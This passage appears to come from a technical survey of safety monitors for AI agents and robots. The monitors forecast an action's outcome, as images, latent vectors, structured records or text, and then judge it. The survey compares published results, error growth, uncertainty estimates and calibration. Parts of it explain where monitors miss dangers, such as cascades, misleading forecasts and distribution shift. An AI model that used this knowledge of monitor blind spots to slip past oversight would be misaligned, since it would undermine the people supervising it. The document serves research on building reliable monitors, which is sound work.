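Text did better here. The percentages fit a set of 116 tasks, so the text formats beat rendered code by 15 to 17 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, whole-screen descriptions led by two tasks and descriptions of the change by six. Xu and colleagues give no error bars, and differences of a few tasks could easily be due to chance.

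Text forecasts also used far fewer tokens than rendered code. With Gemini 3 Flash, a task took about 57,000 tokens with descriptions of the change, 61,000 with whole-screen descriptions and 217,000 with rendered code. The average forecast was 122 tokens long for a change, 368 for a whole screen and 5,361 for a page of HTML. A page that exceeds the length limit may not render, which leaves the judge with no forecast. Even with descriptions of the change, tasks took 3.4 times as long as with no forecast, and with rendered code they took 9.3 times as long. Better hardware could narrow the gap, since gWorld's developers report about half a second per rendered page.

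### Why text overtook code

Xu and colleagues conclude that rendered code works best on screens like those in the training data, while text works better on unfamiliar ones. Their offline results only partly support this. On apps new to the models, rendered code raised GPT-5.4's step accuracy from 69.2% to 74.2%, while whole-screen descriptions raised it to 70.7%. Unfamiliar apps alone therefore can't explain why code did so much worse online.

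Text entry probably accounts for some of the difference. With Qwen3-VL-32B, code hurt performance most in tasks that involved entering or editing text. When an agent had to rename an audio file, the rendered pages showed jumbled names such as "Record-1 presentation_fGwr.m4a". A sentence like "the new name appears in the field" avoids this error because it doesn't have to reproduce every character.

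The judge's instructions also differed between formats. For text, Xu and colleagues told the judge to consider progress on the task first and to be less confident if the forecast looked unrealistic. For rendered pages, they told it that unreasonable elements probably meant the action had failed. A correct action with a badly forecast result could therefore count as a failure when the forecast was a rendered page, but only as doubtful when it was text. Some of the gap between the formats may come from this difference in wording.

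Unlike the offline test, the online test had no control to measure how well Gemini 3 Flash would choose among three proposals without a forecast. Xu and colleagues observed that the judge's own expectations were often more accurate than the world model's predictions, so part of the improvement may come from proposing three actions and letting a capable model pick one. This matters most for the Qwen agents, because a different and possibly stronger model was choosing for them.

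When Xu and colleagues let the agent propose up to 16 actions per step offline, rendered code kept improving the choice, but the text descriptions became hard to tell apart. This problem would affect a monitor that has to find the safest of many similar actions, though it may not affect one that examines a single action.

### When every format made the agent worse

Every format reduced the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B in Mobile-Agent-v3.5. This agent already planned ahead and reviewed its own work, so its first proposal was right more often, and the judge had more chances to wrongly reject a good action.

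In one task, a dialog box was blocking the screen, and two of the agent's three proposals were the same tap to close it. The world model predicted that the box would stay open for one proposal and disappear for the other, and the judge scored them −0.8 and 0.9 respectively. In another task, the agent had to press a button several times in a row. The forecast wrongly showed no change after a press, so the judge concluded that the agent was stuck in a loop.

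A safety monitor with the same fault would allow or block an identical action depending on chance. Making several forecasts for each action would reveal any disagreement between them but multiply the cost.

The judge in these tests rewarded progress towards the user's goal, and the final score counted completed tasks, so none of the results measures safety. The ranking could be different for a safety monitor, because the same forecasting error can have the opposite effect. If a forecast wrongly shows that an action will change nothing, a judge of progress rejects the action even if it is useful, which wastes time, whereas a judge of safety approves it because an unchanged screen looks harmless.

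In the offline test, text forecasts led the judge to overrate waiting. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at choosing the right type of action fell from 77.2% to 64.2% when it was given descriptions of the change. Unnecessary waiting is a problem for an agent that has to finish a task, but on a phone it is usually safe.

### Predicting danger with or without a forecast of the state

A monitor can also use direct prediction, in which a network learns to estimate the probability of danger from recent observations without forecasting the state. In forecast-then-judge, one network predicts a future image or latent vector and another classifies it as safe or unsafe. Two studies from the University of Florida compared these approaches on image-controlled vehicles and reached opposite conclusions.

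The earlier test, in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2023), used a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track and a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. A neural network controlled each system from camera images. The predictors received the last 15 images of the car, or the last 5 of the pole, and predicted whether the system would be safe a given number of steps later. Like ProbGuard, they estimated what would happen if the existing controller carried on. A monitor could use a prediction of danger to switch to a backup controller, but the test doesn't show how accurate the predictions would be for a newly proposed action.

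Mao and colleagues tried both image and latent forecasts. The latent forecaster predicted a short vector, which a decoder turned back into an image, so the judge received images in both cases.

In the later study, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) kept the two simulations and added a "donkey car", a small physical car that had to stay in its lane. They also tried newer networks. One, the VQ-Transformer, describes each image with a series of codes from a learned list. It predicts the next codes with a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The other latent forecasters in the table use an LSTM, an older type of network for sequences.

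The table compares F1 scores for the racing car, with "safe" as the positive class.

| Study and method | 60 steps ahead | 120 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, direct prediction (LSTM) | 87.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 |
| 2023, latent forecast, then judge (LSTM) | 80.9 | 69.8 | 63.6 |
| 2023, image forecast, then judge | 36.3 | 34.7 | 33.3 |
| 2025, direct prediction (LSTM) | 87.9 | 80.5 | 75.0 |
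| 2025, best direct prediction | 88.0 | 80.9 | 75.1 |
| 2025, latent forecast, then judge (LSTM) | 86.0 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
| 2025, latent forecast, then judge (VQ-Transformer) | 94.6 | 89.4 | 79.0 |

Mao and colleagues (2023) expected direct prediction to do well only at short range, but it held up better than latent forecasting as the horizon grew. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning how a latent state changes over long periods. Their test had equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, so always answering "safe" would have scored 66.7. The latent forecasts in the table scored lower than that at 180 steps.

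Latent forecasts were still far more accurate than image forecasts. The judge classified real pictures of the car as safe or unsafe with 99.7% accuracy, but the predicted pictures were distorted and sometimes had inverted colours. On the pole task, image forecasts scored zero at six or more steps ahead.

Mao and colleagues write that latent forecasts also missed fewer dangers than image forecasts, but their tables show the opposite for some versions. Two of the image-based predictors for the car labeled only about 1% to 3% of unsafe situations safe, but only because they labeled almost everything unsafe, so a monitor using them would almost never let the car drive. The image forecaster was also a small network by current standards, so the result doesn't show whether latent forecasts would beat those of a modern video model.

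### What changed by 2025

The reversal came from better forecast-then-judge systems, since the scores for direct prediction with an LSTM barely changed. A change in horizons can't explain it, because the 2023 study tested the car up to 200 steps ahead and the pole up to 27, about the same range as in 2025.

One important change was the VQ-Transformer, the only forecaster that beat direct prediction on the racing car at all three horizons. Another was that the judge in the 2025 design could read a series of predicted vectors without first turning them into images. The earlier study had tried judges that read vectors and found they performed badly. It also converted its images to greyscale, a step the later study does not mention.

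Some differences may come from how the researchers ran the tests. The 2023 study balanced safe and unsafe cases in both training and testing, while the 2025 study mentions balancing only the training data. Several calibration error values for the racing car also match to the fourth decimal place across the two papers, although the F1 scores differ. The two studies may therefore have scored some of the same networks on different test cases.

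Mao and colleagues (2025) conclude that forecast-then-judge is better at long horizons, but their results for the other two tasks are closer to a draw. Comparing the best version of each approach, forecast-then-judge led on the pole task at 20 steps, with an F1 of 99.1 against 94.5, and the two tied at 10 and 30 steps. On the donkey car, direct prediction led slightly at 30 steps, and the two tied at 60 and 90. All four ties are exact to two decimal places, which would be a strange coincidence for such different networks and may be the result of a copying error.

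For a monitor, the share of unsafe situations that a predictor labels safe matters more than F1. The best forecast-then-judge version had a lower share than the best direct version in eight of the nine comparisons. For the racing car at 180 steps, it missed 34% of unsafe situations, while the best direct version missed 43%. However, no single network was best throughout, and at the longest horizon for each task even the best one missed between 28% and 37%.

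The 2025 study also tested different judges on distorted forecasts. On 500 forecasts of the racing car that looked very different from the training images, an ordinary image judge missed 52.8% of the dangers and a judge that read latent vectors missed 30.8%. An image judge that adapted to each forecast missed only 7.1%. It made several altered copies of the picture, for example by rotating or shifting it, and adjusted its parameters to give a confident, consistent answer across them. So latent forecasts had an advantage over images only when the image judge did not adapt to distortion. Adapting requires extra computation for every check.

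The choice of approach can depend on both accuracy and training requirements. A direct predictor must be completely retrained whenever the designer changes the horizon, while a forecaster can be run further ahead. But forecast-then-judge needs examples of outcomes as well as safety labels. *WebGuard* (2025) describes a guard for web agents. Its designers prompted general language models to predict an action's outcome before rating its risk, but their trained models give only the rating because the designers had no written outcomes to train them on.

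### Three kinds of check on a robot arm

In *WAtcher*, Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared image, latent and structured checks on the same robot tasks. Before the robot's arm carries out a short series of commands, a small video network in its control program predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. A separate network, Safe-Guard, then estimates the risk from the current and predicted images, the arm's position and the commands. If the risk is too high, the arm retreats and the program proposes different commands.

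The whole check adds 32 milliseconds per decision, about the same as DreamGuard's latent check. The predicted images are only 160 by 192 pixels, and the network produces them in two denoising steps, compared with 40 for the diffusion model for phone screens. A falling cup would still be visible at that resolution, but small text would be illegible, so image forecasts are slow mainly when the safety rule depends on fine detail.

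Shan and colleagues trained Safe-Guard on about 25,000 short recordings, mostly simulated, which they labelled by what physically happened. They used the same data to train a latent monitor modelled on the earlier ContactGuard system. The structured check used exact geometry from the simulator to calculate where the arm would go. The researchers made every monitor reject the same share of commands, because a monitor that stops the robot more often prevents more accidents even if its predictions are no better.

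In 400 simulated trials, the share with a hazardous event was 27.0% without a monitor, 15.3% with the latent monitor and 10.8% with Safe-Guard. It was 16.8% when Safe-Guard judged only the current images, the position and the commands, so forecasting images reduced hazardous events by about a third.

The structured check worked best on the events it could calculate. It reduced trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11, but trials in which an object fell or slipped only from 56 to 49. A cup slipping out of a gripper is as hard to put into named variables as the sweets in the open bag. Safe-Guard reduced trials with falls or slips from 56 to 25. It left about 43 hazardous trials in total, which suggests that about 18 involved unwanted contact, compared with 11 for the structured check.

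### No test has isolated the level

These results don't prove that images are better than latent vectors, because each monitor had its own judge. Shan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge the same predicted images as Safe-Guard, together with a drawing of the gripper's path. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of safe commands accepted, was 92.1% for Safe-Guard, 89.4% for the vision-language model and 87.9% for the latent monitor. Changing the judge made a 2.7-point difference, so the 4.2-point gap between Safe-Guard and the latent monitor could come largely from their judges.

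Shan and colleagues kept one judge design fixed while they changed the forecasts, but all the forecasts were images. Adding predicted images of the proposed commands' outcome to the current images raised balanced accuracy by 4.8 points. Adding predictions of what the control program would normally do next raised it by only 1.1 points, so the benefit came mainly from forecasting the particular action under review. The outcome images helped most with falls and slips, where they added 7.9 points, compared with 2.6 for contacts, since the commands alone already reveal most collisions. Lin and colleagues likewise tested their monitor with and without a forecast, but only at the latent level.

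*MobileGrail* (2026) describes a related test of a guard for phone agents. Every version started from the same small language model but recorded the task so far in a different way. A record with fixed fields gave better results than a free-form summary, which also made the guard's outputs 60% longer. This supports structured information over free text, but the records described the past rather than forecasting the future.

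No published test appears to keep the safety judge fixed and vary the forecast across images, latent vectors, named variables and words. One reason is that a network that takes vectors as input can't process sentences. A vision-language model could at least judge the same set of dangerous and harmless actions from predicted screenshots, records and descriptions, with identical instructions each time. To include latent forecasts, researchers would first have to decode them into images or words, which can add many errors, as the 2023 vehicle study shows. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence for any one level comes from comparisons in which something else also changed.

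### A fast check before a slow one

Because the checks differ so much in speed, a monitor could run a fast one on every step and a slow one only on the steps that look suspicious. Engineers call this a cascade. Suppose a latent check takes 25 milliseconds, like DreamGuard's, and flags 10% of steps. A language check then examines those steps and takes 1.65 seconds, like the one Yu and colleagues built for SeerGuard. The average time per step is

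$$0.025 + 0.10 \times 1.65 = 0.19 \text{ seconds}$$

This is almost nine times as fast as running the language check on every step. A flagged step still takes nearly 1.7 seconds, which is fine for a payment but too slow for a moving robot arm. The calculation is only an illustration, because DreamGuard and SeerGuard monitor different kinds of agent. A real cascade would need two checks that work on the same kind.

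The saving reduces safety, because the second check never runs on an unsafe step that the first one passes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are unsafe, and the latent check flags 100 steps, including 15 of the unsafe ones. The cascade can then catch at most 15, however good the language check is. If the language check recognises 80% of unsafe steps, it would catch 16 of the 20 on its own but only about 12 in the cascade, assuming the two checks' errors are independent.

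The cascade also raises fewer false alarms. If the language check wrongly stops 20% of safe steps, then used alone it would stop 196 of the 980 safe steps. In the cascade it examines only 85 safe steps and stops about 17.

The designer should therefore set the first check's threshold to miss as few dangers as possible, even if it flags many harmless steps. If it flagged 30% of steps, the average time would rise to 0.52 seconds. But a lower threshold helps only if the latent vector contains some sign of the danger.

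A monitor can also send some steps to the second check whatever the result of the first. A simple rule could send every payment, deletion and change of permissions. Sending a random 5% of the remaining steps would let engineers estimate how many dangers the first check misses. In the example, that random sample would raise the average time from 0.19 to 0.26 seconds, but the second check would still receive only about one in twenty of the dangers the first check missed.

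## How far ahead each kind of forecast can be trusted

To forecast several steps ahead, most monitors run the world model repeatedly, using each predicted state as the input for the next prediction. An error in one prediction therefore carries into the next. Because the model was trained on real states, a slightly wrong predicted state may also be unlike anything in its training data, which makes the next prediction even less accurate.

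### How a small error grows

Suppose the world model's error in a single step is at most $e$. Suppose also that two states a distance $d$ apart lead, after the same action, to next states at most $Ld$ apart. The number $L$ is the system's sensitivity. If $E_k$ is the accumulated error after $k$ steps, the next prediction adds a new error of up to $e$ and multiplies the old one by up to $L$:

$$E_{k+1}\le e+L\,E_k$$

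The forecast starts from the true state, so $E_0=0$, $E_1\le e$ and $E_2\le e+Le$. After $H$ steps the error is at most

$$E_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}$$

If distances are in metres, $e=0.01$ is an error of one centimetre per step. With $L=1.1$, the bound on the total error is about 32 centimetres after 15 steps ($H=15$) and 1.64 metres after 30. With $L=1$, the errors add up without compounding, to at most 15 centimetres after 15 steps. With $L=0.9$, the total never exceeds 10 centimetres, however long the forecast.

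*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves a version of the bound for systems that involve chance, where $L$ can be the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's. In many systems the errors partly cancel, so the bound is too pessimistic. It can also be too optimistic, because the error must stay within $e$ in every state the forecast passes through, and developers usually measure only the average error on recorded data.

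The formula is most useful for structured forecasts, where an engineer can measure errors in metres and estimate $L$ from physics. An error of 0.01 in a latent vector has no unit and may or may not matter for safety. Contact between objects is a problem at every level of abstraction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) attributes the unreliability of long forecasts in tasks involving contact partly to sudden changes in the system's behaviour. For example, a bag of sweets spills when it is tilted past a critical angle, so near that angle a tiny error in the forecast tilt can change the outcome, and no moderate value of $L$ can account for this.

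### When each step is right or wrong

Forecasts of symbols and sentences are often simpler to score by counting each step as right or wrong. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten steps of a forecast are right is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. For all ten to be right 95% of the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.5% per step.

Real errors are rarely independent. One wrong step can cause several more, while some errors have no later effect. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such errors matter in text-based environments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict each environment's next response and let agents act on these predictions alone, then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is the success rate of the replayed actions divided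 by the agents' success rate when they act in the real environment from the start.

| Environment | Next response exactly right | Average consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, nearly a third of the predictions failed to match, but most plans still worked, because a different wording of the same fact counts as an error in the first column but doesn't lower the score in the second. WebShop had more exact matches but much less consistency. The model can't predict which products a search will return, so it makes some up, and the agent then plans around them.

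When the researchers started the forecast from real search results, the ratio for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Most of that drift therefore came from not having the real search results rather than from small errors building up. A monitor for a shopping agent could run the search, which is harmless, and forecast only what follows.

### Starting again from real data

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, use real data in a similar way to train agents. Their agent learns partly from short forecasts that start from recorded states, rather than from forecasts of whole episodes. In the numerical example above, the error is at most 0.06 after five steps and 0.32 after fifteen. Many short forecasts from different starting points can cover a long task without any of them drifting far. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the method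 by estimating where the model is accurate and adjusting the forecasts accordingly.

The short practice runs that Nakamura and colleagues used to train their latent safety filter follow the same idea. A monitor also starts a new forecast whenever an observation arrives, so a robot's forecast for fifteen steps ahead only has to be good enough to choose the next command. This doesn't help with an irreversible action, such as sending an email, because the observation that would correct the forecast arrives after the action has been taken.

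Some monitors forecast only a limited number of steps and use another method to assess safety beyond them. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield imagines 15 steps, then relies on a safety critic's learned estimate for later ones. A predictive safety filter uses a terminal safe set for the same purpose, with a proof that the system can stay safe once it reaches that set. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a reliable short forecast does not show that a long-term safety condition holds, since a decision may depend on what happens after the forecast ends.

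### Keeping the machine close to the forecast

Control engineers have another option, which is to make the real system follow the forecast. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe a safety filter that plans a backup path with an idealised model. A feedback controller then corrects the machine whenever it strays from that path. If $z$ is the planned state, $v$ the planned command and $x$ the measured state, the machine receives the command

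$$u=v+K(x-z)$$

where $K$ sets the strength of the correction. The difference between the real and planned states then stays inside a fixed region around the path, called a robust tube, provided that disturbances stay within known limits.

Suppose, as before, that the system multiplies any error by 1.1 at each step and a disturbance adds at most 0.01. If the correction lowers the multiplier to 0.6, the error cannot exceed $0.01/(1-0.6)=0.025$. The filter plans a path that stays at least 0.025 inside every safety limit, so the real machine stays within the limits. The filter also has to keep part of the command range free for corrections.

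The margins in Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter for nonlinear systems, described earlier, grow according to the same error formula with $L=\sqrt{\rho}$, which feedback keeps just below 1. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2019) uses a probabilistic tube, which contains the true state with a probability that the designer specifies.

Tubes are the only one of these remedies with a proof that covers every step, but they need measured variables and a way to push the system back towards the plan. An office assistant cannot make that kind of correction once strangers have downloaded a file.

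### Skipping the steps in between

A model can also predict a distant state directly. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a network called DPWM to predict only the final state, given the current state and a sequence of up to 100 actions. They compared it with ADM, which was trained on sequences of at most three actions, and MoSim, which uses built-in physics to predict one step at a time. The table gives the mean squared error for the "cheetah", a simulated running robot.

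| Steps ahead | DPWM | ADM | MoSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 17.40 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 25.61 | 11.00 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 34.08 | No finite result |

The gain comes mostly from the training horizon. On a simulated humanoid, where the researchers used a different error scale, training ADM on sequences of up to 100 actions cut its error at 100 steps from 0.78 to 0.30, close to DPWM's 0.27, but raised its error at one step from 0.14 to 0.34. A monitor that needs both short-range and long-range forecasts might do better with two models.

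Direct prediction makes training harder, as Li, Xia and colleagues acknowledge, because the combined effect of 100 actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. It also leaves out what happens along the way, so a robot may knock over a vase at step 40 and be standing in a safe place at step 100. DPWM can predict the intermediate states if it is given shorter pieces of the action sequence, but nothing ensures that the separate predictions are consistent with each other. DPWM also needs the actions in advance, which is realistic for a robot with a plan but not for an assistant that decides what to do after reading each page.

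SafePred's long-term description avoids this requirement by giving only the action's broad effect on the task. A coarse forecast like this can stay right for longer because many different futures fit it. Suppose the fifteen-step forecast puts a cart 4.5 metres from a wall, with an error of up to 0.32 metres. The cart is then certain to be between 4 and 5 metres from the wall, but it may well not be between 4.4 and 4.6 metres from it. Similarly, the forecast "the agent will reach the payment page" holds whichever delivery option the agent picks, but it leaves out the total, which depends on that option.

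Whether it is worth giving up detail for accuracy depends on the rule. A coarse forecast that is right 80% of the time is better than a chain of ten detailed steps that is right 60% of the time, as long as the coarse forecast includes the fact needed to check the rule. Even then, it may not show when the danger will arise, which determines how long the monitor can wait before intervening. Distant risks are also harder to catch, as Mao and colleagues' vehicle tests showed.

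### How a forecast can report its own uncertainty

A monitor can rely on a long forecast more safely if the forecast comes with an estimate of its uncertainty. A structured forecast can give a range or a probability for each variable, such as "3 to 4 metres" or "90% likely to be shared". With images or sentences, the monitor can generate several forecasts and check where they differ. With sentences, it can also prompt the language model for a confidence estimate. A latent model can predict a spread around each number in the vector.

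These methods can fail to distinguish uncertainty caused by chance in the outcome from uncertainty caused by a lack of similar training data. The difference matters because a robot can't avoid all chance, but it can avoid situations unlike any in the training data.

Agreement between several forecasts doesn't show that they are right, because they may all reflect the same false assumption in the language model. For example, ten sampled forecasts may all include a confirmation page before an account is deleted, even though the app doesn't have one.

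### Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe

A latent safety filter can be badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car was about to enter a forbidden area that never appeared in the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a monitor that checked only that state would have missed the error.

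Their filter, UNISafe, therefore checks how well the model has learned the step from the current vector and action to the next vector. It trains five or ten additional networks to predict this step, and each outputs a most likely vector and a spread. The uncertainty score $u$ is the spread of all the predictions pooled together minus the average spread of the individual predictions (more precisely, a difference of entropies). The score is zero if the networks all predict the same wide range of outcomes, because the spread then reflects chance in the outcome rather than disagreement among the networks, and high if each network predicts a different, narrow range.

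UNISafe treats a step as a failure if its score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. It does this by changing the safety margin to

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\ell(z)$ is the usual classifier score and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the step is too unfamiliar. The value function then works as before, so the filter steers away early from situations that would lead to either. If even its own safety policy would take an unfamiliar step, the robot can halt and ask for help.

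In the first test, the training data contained 1,000 safe drives and no failures. UNISafe still recognised 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. A method that scored only how familiar the predicted vector looked recognised 56% of the unsafe states.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The researchers ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

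| Filter | Safe successes | Failures | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty score | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Score that mixes chance and unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter and completed slightly more runs. Mixing the two sources of uncertainty prevented a few more failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. UNISafe also prevented more tower collapses than the ordinary filter when 50 recorded failures were replayed on a real robot arm playing Jenga.

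Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the step is familiar. In *When World Models Lie*, for example, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's networks had all learned from the same drives, so they made the same wrong prediction, and their uncertainty score stayed low until the car crashed.

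Cao and Bansal's filter measures its prediction error instead of estimating it, by comparing the vector it predicted at each step with the one the encoder computes from the new observation. Recent errors set the radius of a region around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value it finds in that region. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately, the region grew, and the car turned away in time.

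Another test of the filters used a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the world model received out-of-date camera images, the new filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best older one. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, roughly twice as long as with the other filters. But the new method can react only after a prediction has gone wrong, so it suits a car on a slippery road better than a single irreversible payment.

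### Setting a margin from past errors

Developers can use split conformal calibration to set thresholds such as UNISafe's $\epsilon$ from held-out data (recordings not used to train the model) instead of guessing them.

Suppose a robot arm carries cups past a vase. In nine held-out runs, the developers record how many centimetres closer the arm came to the vase than forecast, and sort the results: 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 12. They want a margin that covers the error at least 80% of the time, so the acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ is 0.2. With $n$ recorded errors, they take the error at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is position 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is 7 centimetres. If the forecast leaves 10 centimetres between the arm and the vase, the monitor assumes a gap of only 3 centimetres.

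If the tenth run resembles the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it takes one of the top two, and so exceeds the margin, is at most 20%. This works for any forecast that gives a numerical error, even from a poor model, though a poor model needs a larger margin. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 runs, because with only nine the margin would have to be the tenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist.

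The guarantee is an average over all runs. If 80% of the lifts are easy and 20% are difficult, a margin that holds in every easy lift and fails in every difficult one could still meet the 80% target. The guarantee also covers only one error per run. For a forecast of many steps, developers can set the margin using the largest error in each run, so that the guarantee applies to all the steps together.

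Seo and colleagues calibrate the alarm threshold on whole runs but allow a few steps in each run to exceed it. For the block task, they used 100 runs to guarantee that in at least 95% of new runs like these, at least 95% of the steps stay below the threshold. This limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't guarantee that any particular share of unfamiliar situations will set off an alarm.

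### When the agent or the environment changes

The ranking argument requires the new run and the old ones to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A change in the environment breaks exchangeability. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives examples from driving, such as denser traffic or poorer visibility. The effect can be large, as when DreamGuard's thresholds caused far more false alarms on AgentDojo than on the benchmark used for training.

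A new agent can also break the guarantee, because it visits different states. In SciWorld, a world model trained only on GPT-4o's actions had a consistency ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. When Li, Wang and colleagues trained it on the same number of runs from four different agents, the ratio rose to 0.81.

The monitor's own safety margin can change the behaviour it is forecasting. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Suppose calibration leads a car to keep a larger distance from pedestrians. Pedestrians may respond by stepping out more readily, so the recorded errors no longer reflect how they behave. New recordings would lead to another margin and another change in behaviour.

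If the developers can prove that a change of policy alters each error by at most 2 centimetres, they can raise the 7-centimetre margin to 9 and keep the 80% guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses bounds of this kind. It notes that some other repairs give weaker guarantees, such as achieving the right error rate only on average over the long run.

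Cao and Bansal's filter uses such a repair, adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the margin after each miss and shrinks it slightly after each success. With their settings, the share of misses over $T$ steps differs from the 20% target by at most $17/T$, whatever the environment does. At 15 steps per second, this bound falls to ten percentage points after about 11 seconds. It limits only the share of misses over the whole period, so every forecast in a critical second could still miss.

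The margin is also capped, because a very large region contains vectors that correspond to nothing real. With the cap, the guarantee again requires exchangeable runs. For the tomato task, it guarantees only that in at least 75% of new runs, the fraction of steps where the error exceeds the margin is at most $0.45 + 17/T$. The filter's rescue manoeuvres can break even this guarantee if the calibration runs contain nothing like them. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for the method than the guarantee.

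## How a forecast can be checked

Engineers can check whether a monitor's forecast is true, whether the safety verdict follows from it, and whether a person can understand it before the action has to run. A forecast can pass one check and fail another. In the white T-shirt example from Yu and colleagues, the forecast was true and easy to read, but the verdict was doubtful. DreamGuard could get both the forecast and the verdict right but still give the user only a risk score.

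### Whether the verdict follows

When a forecast consists of named variables, a program checks it against a fixed rule, and anyone can repeat the check. If the forecast shows an HR-only file becoming public and the rule forbids that, the program must return "block". For a shield, a proof extends this check to every state in the model, but not to events the model leaves out, such as the burst pipe at the water tank.

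A verdict on a language forecast is harder to check because the judge is usually a neural network, and the reason it gives may not be what produced the verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so if SeerGuard writes its description, label and rationale in that order, the rationale can't influence the label. The description can, but the model also receives the screenshot as input, and the label may depend on that instead.

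Developers can test whether a verdict depended on the forecast by editing the forecast and leaving everything else unchanged. Suppose a monitor blocks an email after predicting that the customer list will go "to an outside address". The developers replace those words with "to the user's own manager" and run the judge again. If it still blocks the email, the recipient in the forecast probably didn't determine the verdict. Xiong and colleagues ran a coarser test, removing Vanguard's forecasts at run time. It showed that the judge used the forecasts overall, but not which verdicts depended on them.

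The same test works for images. Developers can cover the total on a predicted payment page and see whether the verdict changes.

For latent forecasts, a classifier or value function turns the vector into a score. The calculation is repeatable, but a network learns it from data, and any guarantee may cover only part of it. In AnySafe, for example, the conformal guarantee covers only the similarity measure. The filter applies the same threshold to its value function, which reinforcement learning approximates with an error that Agrawal and colleagues assume is small. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the value the filter uses to decide whether the robot may proceed.

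### Whether a person can understand it in time

A sentence is the easiest forecast to read. A short record is nearly as easy if its fields have clear names, but a string of ones and zeros like ProbGuard's needs a key. People quickly take in the general look of a predicted screenshot but need longer to find one wrong recipient or amount in it. Video takes even longer to check. The people who judged Google DeepMind's simulated robots watched eight-second clips, so watching one clip for each of six possible plans would take 48 seconds.

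The time a user has to check a forecast depends on the action. A user can spend ten seconds checking a payment. But if a phone agent takes 40 steps and each description takes five seconds to read, reading them all takes more than three minutes, perhaps longer than doing the task by hand. It makes more sense to show only the steps that the monitor flags. Nobody can review the decisions of a robot filter that runs 15 times a second as they are made, so people have to approve its rules beforehand and study its records afterwards.

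### Comparing the forecast with what happened

After an allowed action runs, the monitor can score its forecast against the next observation. The appropriate measure of error depends on the forecast's level of abstraction.

| Level | Error measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Average difference between pixels, or between features that a vision network extracts | A small detail that decides the verdict |
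| Latent | Distance between the predicted vector and the encoded new observation | Anything the encoder dropped |
| Structured | Number of fields that differ, or the error in metres, degrees or dollars | Anything without a field |
| Language | Share of yes-or-no questions about the next state that the forecast answers correctly | Anything nobody asked about |

A small pixel error can hide a dangerous difference. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024) make this point about physical states in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*. In the pole-balancing task, for example, images of the pole at 5 and 7 degrees from upright differ in only a few pixels, but only the second is a failure. Comparing extracted features instead of pixels makes the score better reflect the meaning of the scene, but it can miss local visual errors. *Learning Robotic World Models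 with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (2026) therefore trains a robot's world model on both semantic and visual feedback.

For sentences, questions such as "Can people outside the company open this folder?" avoid penalising a correct forecast for its wording.

Even a perfect score covers only what the monitor can observe, so it wouldn't reveal a leak that the real sharing window doesn't show. The next observation also leaves out delayed effects. For example, SafePred's prediction that a login will eventually fail can't be checked until the agent tries to log in.

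### Blocked actions leave no record

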